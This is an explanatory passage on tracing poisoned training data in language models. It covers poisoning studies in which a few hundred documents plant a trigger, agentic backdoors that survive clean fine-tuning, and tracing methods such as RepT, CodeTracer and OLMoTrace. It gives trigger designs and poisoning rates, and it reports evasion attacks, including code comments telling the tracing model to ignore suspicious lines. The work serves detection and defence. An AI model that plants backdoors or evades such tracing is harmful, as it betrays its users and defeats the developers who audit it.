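An investigator could also use unlearning instead of the slower retraining test to check the suspects from a fingerprint query.

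## Tracing poisoned text in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, much as a face recogniser gives a probability to every person it was trained to recognise. An answer of 450 tokens therefore contains 450 predictions, and an investigator has to decide which of them matter. CalTrain searches only the training examples with the predicted label, but text has no such label to narrow the search. If a model writes insecure code, each word in it may also occur in millions of harmless documents.

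Language models also go through several rounds of training. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Next they post-train it, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers and then rewarding it for giving good ones. Poison can enter in any round. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), for example, discusses attacks on coding agents through poisoned datasets and model checkpoints.

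Pretraining uses by far the most data. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in the training data of the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Only 1.7 million of these documents belong to post-training.

### How many documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

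As with images, clean data does little to counteract a trigger it doesn't contain, but it can weaken the attack slightly. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They then continued training on clean text alone, and the attack success rate slowly fell.

During fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training.

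### A backdoor that emerges after clean fine-tuning

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test on agents, which are models that issue commands to a computer. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned text meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They then post-trained the models on clean data only.

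One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could come up in a user's own request. For each test prompt, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers and counted a success if at least one contained the command. The table also gives the share of single answers that contained it:

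| Model size (parameters) | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, single answer | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages of three training runs, and the runs differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Models trained without poison never issued the command.

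A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents here. Hu and colleagues tried lower rates on the largest model with the rare string, in one run each. Success by the 1-in-32 measure fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The slightly higher figure for 2,500 documents is probably due to chance. In five other runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the attack never worked. A few hundred documents can be enough to make a model write gibberish, but they were not enough to plant a command that survives post-training in models of these sizes.

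These experiments also show how an investigator could blame the wrong data. Right after pretraining, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the command for 2.9% of the prompts with the file path. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it did so for 55.9%, because it had learned the format in which agents receive requests and reply. Someone who tested a saved copy of the model from each round would see the backdoor emerge during fine-tuning and might search for the poison in the clean fine-tuning data.

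A document's resemblance to the poisoned behaviour may also be a poor guide to whether it caused that behaviour. On the largest model, poisoned documents that described the association in ordinary prose succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with only 3.2% for documents that imitated an agent's conversations.

### RepT: comparing hidden states and their gradients

Tracing is easier when the poison is in the fine-tuning data, where each example is a prompt and an answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents RepT, a method for this case. RepT extends fingerprints to a language model's hidden states, the feature vectors that each layer computes for each token.

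The investigator first chooses a layer. Using a small set of examples, they compare each layer's hidden states with those of the layer before it and pick the layer where the similarity is lowest. If no layer stands out, they use the last one. They then record two vectors from that layer for every training example:

- H, the hidden state of the prompt's last token. By this point the model has read the whole prompt, so H serves as a summary of it.
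- g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of the answer's first token. It shows how that hidden state would have to change to make the training answer more likely.

RepT joins the two vectors into one and compares examples by cosine similarity:

score = (H · H′ + g · g′) / (√(‖H‖² + ‖g‖²) √(‖H′‖² + ‖g′‖²))

H and g come from the training example, and H′ and g′ come from the prompt and the bad answer under investigation. Influence methods take gradients with respect to the model's billions of weights. A hidden state in a 7-billion-parameter model has only about 4,000 numbers, so the gradient with respect to it is much shorter.

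In the last layer, apart from a final rescaling step, the gradient is

g = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k

where p_k is the probability the model gives to token k, y_k is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others, and w_k is the list of weights for token k's score. The gradient therefore depends on what the answer contains, whereas H depends only on the prompt. If the model has learned the answer almost perfectly, g is close to zero and H dominates the score. RepT thus adds the two comparisons, while the last-layer formula for influence multiplies them, so a well-learned poisoned example can still score highly.

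Suppose H and g have two numbers each, and the investigator compares a bad answer with two training examples:

| Example | H | g | Cosine, H only | RepT score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bad answer under investigation | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | – | – |
| Poisoned | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Clean, same topic | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The clean example has the same hidden state, H, as the bad answer, so comparing hidden states alone ranks it first. RepT also compares gradients, and it ranks the poisoned example first because the clean example's different answer makes its gradient point the opposite way. When Li and colleagues searched for harmful training examples, using both vectors also worked better than using either alone.

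For the backdoor test, they took 5,000 general instructions with answers and poisoned 250 of them, or 5%. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked at least 99.2% of the time on all three models they tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also planted harmful answers and two kinds of false fact, and compared RepT with six gradient-based methods. The ranges cover the three models:

| Planted examples | Share of the data | AUPRC, RepT | AUPRC, best other method |
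|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoor | 5% | 1.000 | 0.050–0.113 |
| Harmful answers | 5% | 0.997–1.000 | 0.591–0.728 |
| Silver called sodium | 10% | 0.988–0.998 | 0.588–0.723 |
| Canada called Korea | 10% | 0.932–0.962 | 0.540–0.748 |

On the backdoor, the other methods did little better than a random ranking, which would score about 0.05. Li and colleagues say this is because poisoned and clean examples were very similar in this test. As in the earlier language-model test, averaging over a whole answer also dilutes the part the attacker changed.

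RepT can also score each token in a training example. When a model output "Na", the symbol for sodium, as the symbol for silver, the highest-scoring token in the training examples was "Na". In a long document, these scores could show a reviewer where to look.

The near-perfect scores come from easy tests. In the poisoned examples that the paper prints, every prompt starts with the same trigger and every answer contains the same insult, so a simple text search would find them too. None of the clean examples contained the trigger, unlike in the harder backdoor test described earlier. The false facts all concerned silver or Canada and were mixed into general instructions. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the examples RepT found, so the tests don't show whether removing them would have eliminated the backdoor.

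### CodeTracer: searching for the same security flaw

Gao and colleagues did carry out a removal test. They built CodeTracer to trace insecure code completions to fine-tuning files, a task on which the method of Shan and colleagues had done poorly. CodeTracer starts from a prompt and the insecure code that the model wrote in response, and has three steps:

1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the code and describes its security flaw: what the code does, what its simplest form would be, and how someone might disguise it. Gao and colleagues call this description a fingerprint, but it is text, not a vector.
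2. A code-embedding model turns the insecure snippet into a vector. It does the same for every function in the fine-tuning files, and each file gets the cosine similarity of its closest function. The 500 files with the highest scores go on to the last step.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Taking the closest function in each file matters because the malicious part may be a few lines in a long program, and a single vector for the whole file would mostly reflect the harmless code around those lines.

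Gao and colleagues ran their main tests on the same data they had used to test Shan and colleagues' method, usually with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. One planted flaw switched off the check that a website is genuine. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it traced cut the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3% in every case. Tracing one completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

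CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. This was less than 0.1% of the clean data, but with only 20 poisoned files, precision was between about 22% and 44%. Some of the clean files may contain the same flaw because an ordinary programmer made a mistake. CodeTracer would treat these the same as poisoned files, since it never examines the model and can't measure whether a file affected the answer. A provider may want to remove such files anyway, but shouldn't accuse the people who wrote them of poisoning.

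The ten tracing methods in the main comparison missed at least 17% of the poisoned files, and usually more than half. However, only Shan and colleagues' method was designed to search training data. Most of the others trace an answer to passages in the model's prompt, and three look for the step where a group of AI agents went wrong. Gao and colleagues left out gradient-based methods such as GAS because providers don't usually keep gradients from training.

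They also tested attackers who know how CodeTracer works. One attack padded the malicious functions with unrelated code to change their vectors. Another added comments telling the language model to ignore the suspicious lines. CodeTracer still missed very few poisoned files. But a fabricated report can mislead both CodeTracer and the method of Shan and colleagues, so a person should review the reports.

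In a larger test with 8 million clean files, CodeTracer still found the poison. It passes on only 500 files, so it can never flag more than 500, however large the dataset. If more than 500 files are poisoned, one search can't find them all.

### Searching pretraining data for matching text

Even 8 million files are only about 1/400 of the number of documents used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. RepT would also need changes to work on most pretraining documents, because those documents aren't divided into prompts and answers.

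OLMoTrace searches the whole training set of this model, including the post-training data, for exact copies of passages from the model's answer. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, without reading all 4.6 trillion tokens. For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the longer and rarer passages and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes 4.5 seconds for an average answer, using an index stored on 40 terabytes of disks.

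Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer, and they did not test it on poisoned data. It might find the source of a backdoor that always produces the same unusual command, if the poisoned documents contain that command. It would be much less useful against the gibberish attack, whose poisoned documents contain random tokens that needn't reappear in the answer. The trigger might be easier to find, but OLMoTrace searches for passages from the answer, and the trigger is in the prompt.

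Exact matching also fails when text changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens when variables had been renamed, because each new name breaks the match.

A search for similar content can tolerate such changes but may return documents that only cover the same topic. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine language models further on invented encyclopedia articles, then asked the models about facts in those articles. The collection they searched for the sources also contained articles on the same topics without the crucial facts. On average, the best existing search method ranked the true source in its top ten results 37.3% of the time, and their own method did so 52.2%.

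### Measuring influence at pretraining scale

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a gradient-based method, TrackStar, to all 365 million passages used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and scaled it to length 1. The resulting index was 87 terabytes.

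They tested it on 5,415 factual questions. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage that a method had found, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

| Method | Found a passage stating the fact in its top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Text embeddings from a separate model | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
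| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state a given fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. Many of TrackStar's passages only mentioned one of the names involved or made a certain kind of answer seem more likely. An investigator who searches for text that matches a wrong answer could therefore miss the documents that did most to cause it.

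Some wrong answers have no clear source. Among 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, TrackStar found a passage supporting the wrong answer for only 28.5%, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. For the rest, the wrong answer often seemed to be based on partial information, such as a link between a surname and a country. Chang and colleagues did not poison the training data, so their results don't show whether TrackStar could find a few hundred poisoned passages.

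Gradient-based methods don't always find the right documents either. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) includes a test with distracting documents in which eight of these methods had document scores of 0.10 or lower, while keyword search scored at least 0.94.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes what may be the closest thing to a fingerprint query on a large language model, a search built for a model called Steerling. Its developers thought influence functions would take too much computation at their scale, so they retrieve the passages whose vectors are most similar to the model's output. A different model produces the passages' vectors, which makes them harder to match with Steerling's own hidden states. That other model may also respond only weakly to a trigger it was never trained on.

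### What a fingerprint for every document would cost

Storing fingerprints for a pretraining set would be expensive but possible. The following estimates are for the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. The first row assumes two bytes per number, and the others use the sizes reported for RepT and TrackStar:

| Stored for each document | Size per document | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fingerprint of 4,096 numbers | 8 kilobytes | 26 terabytes |
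| RepT vectors, model with 7 billion parameters | 14 kilobytes | 44 terabytes |
| RepT vectors, model with 70 billion parameters | 64 kilobytes | about 200 terabytes |
| TrackStar gradient | about 240 kilobytes | about 750 terabytes |

The simplest fingerprints would need less space than OLMoTrace's disks provide. But the documents average about 1,460 tokens, so a single vector for a whole document might barely reflect one poisoned sentence. A separate fingerprint for every 100 tokens would raise the total in the first row to about 380 terabytes.

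Computing the fingerprints would be a bigger obstacle. CalTrain's extra pass through the data adds relatively little computation because an image classifier trains on the same photographs many times, but a language model may train on most of its pretraining documents only once. By a common rule of thumb, running text through a model takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so fingerprinting every document could add about a third to the computation for pretraining. The developer would have to fingerprint the documents again after post-training.

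Even with a false alarm rate of one in a million, an investigator would flag about 3,200 clean documents, and checking the flagged documents by retraining would be slow. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 graphics processors to pretrain their 4-billion-parameter model, and the most widely used models are far larger. Unlearning the flagged documents would be faster, but the investigator would have to check that the unlearning hadn't simply damaged the model's ability to answer.
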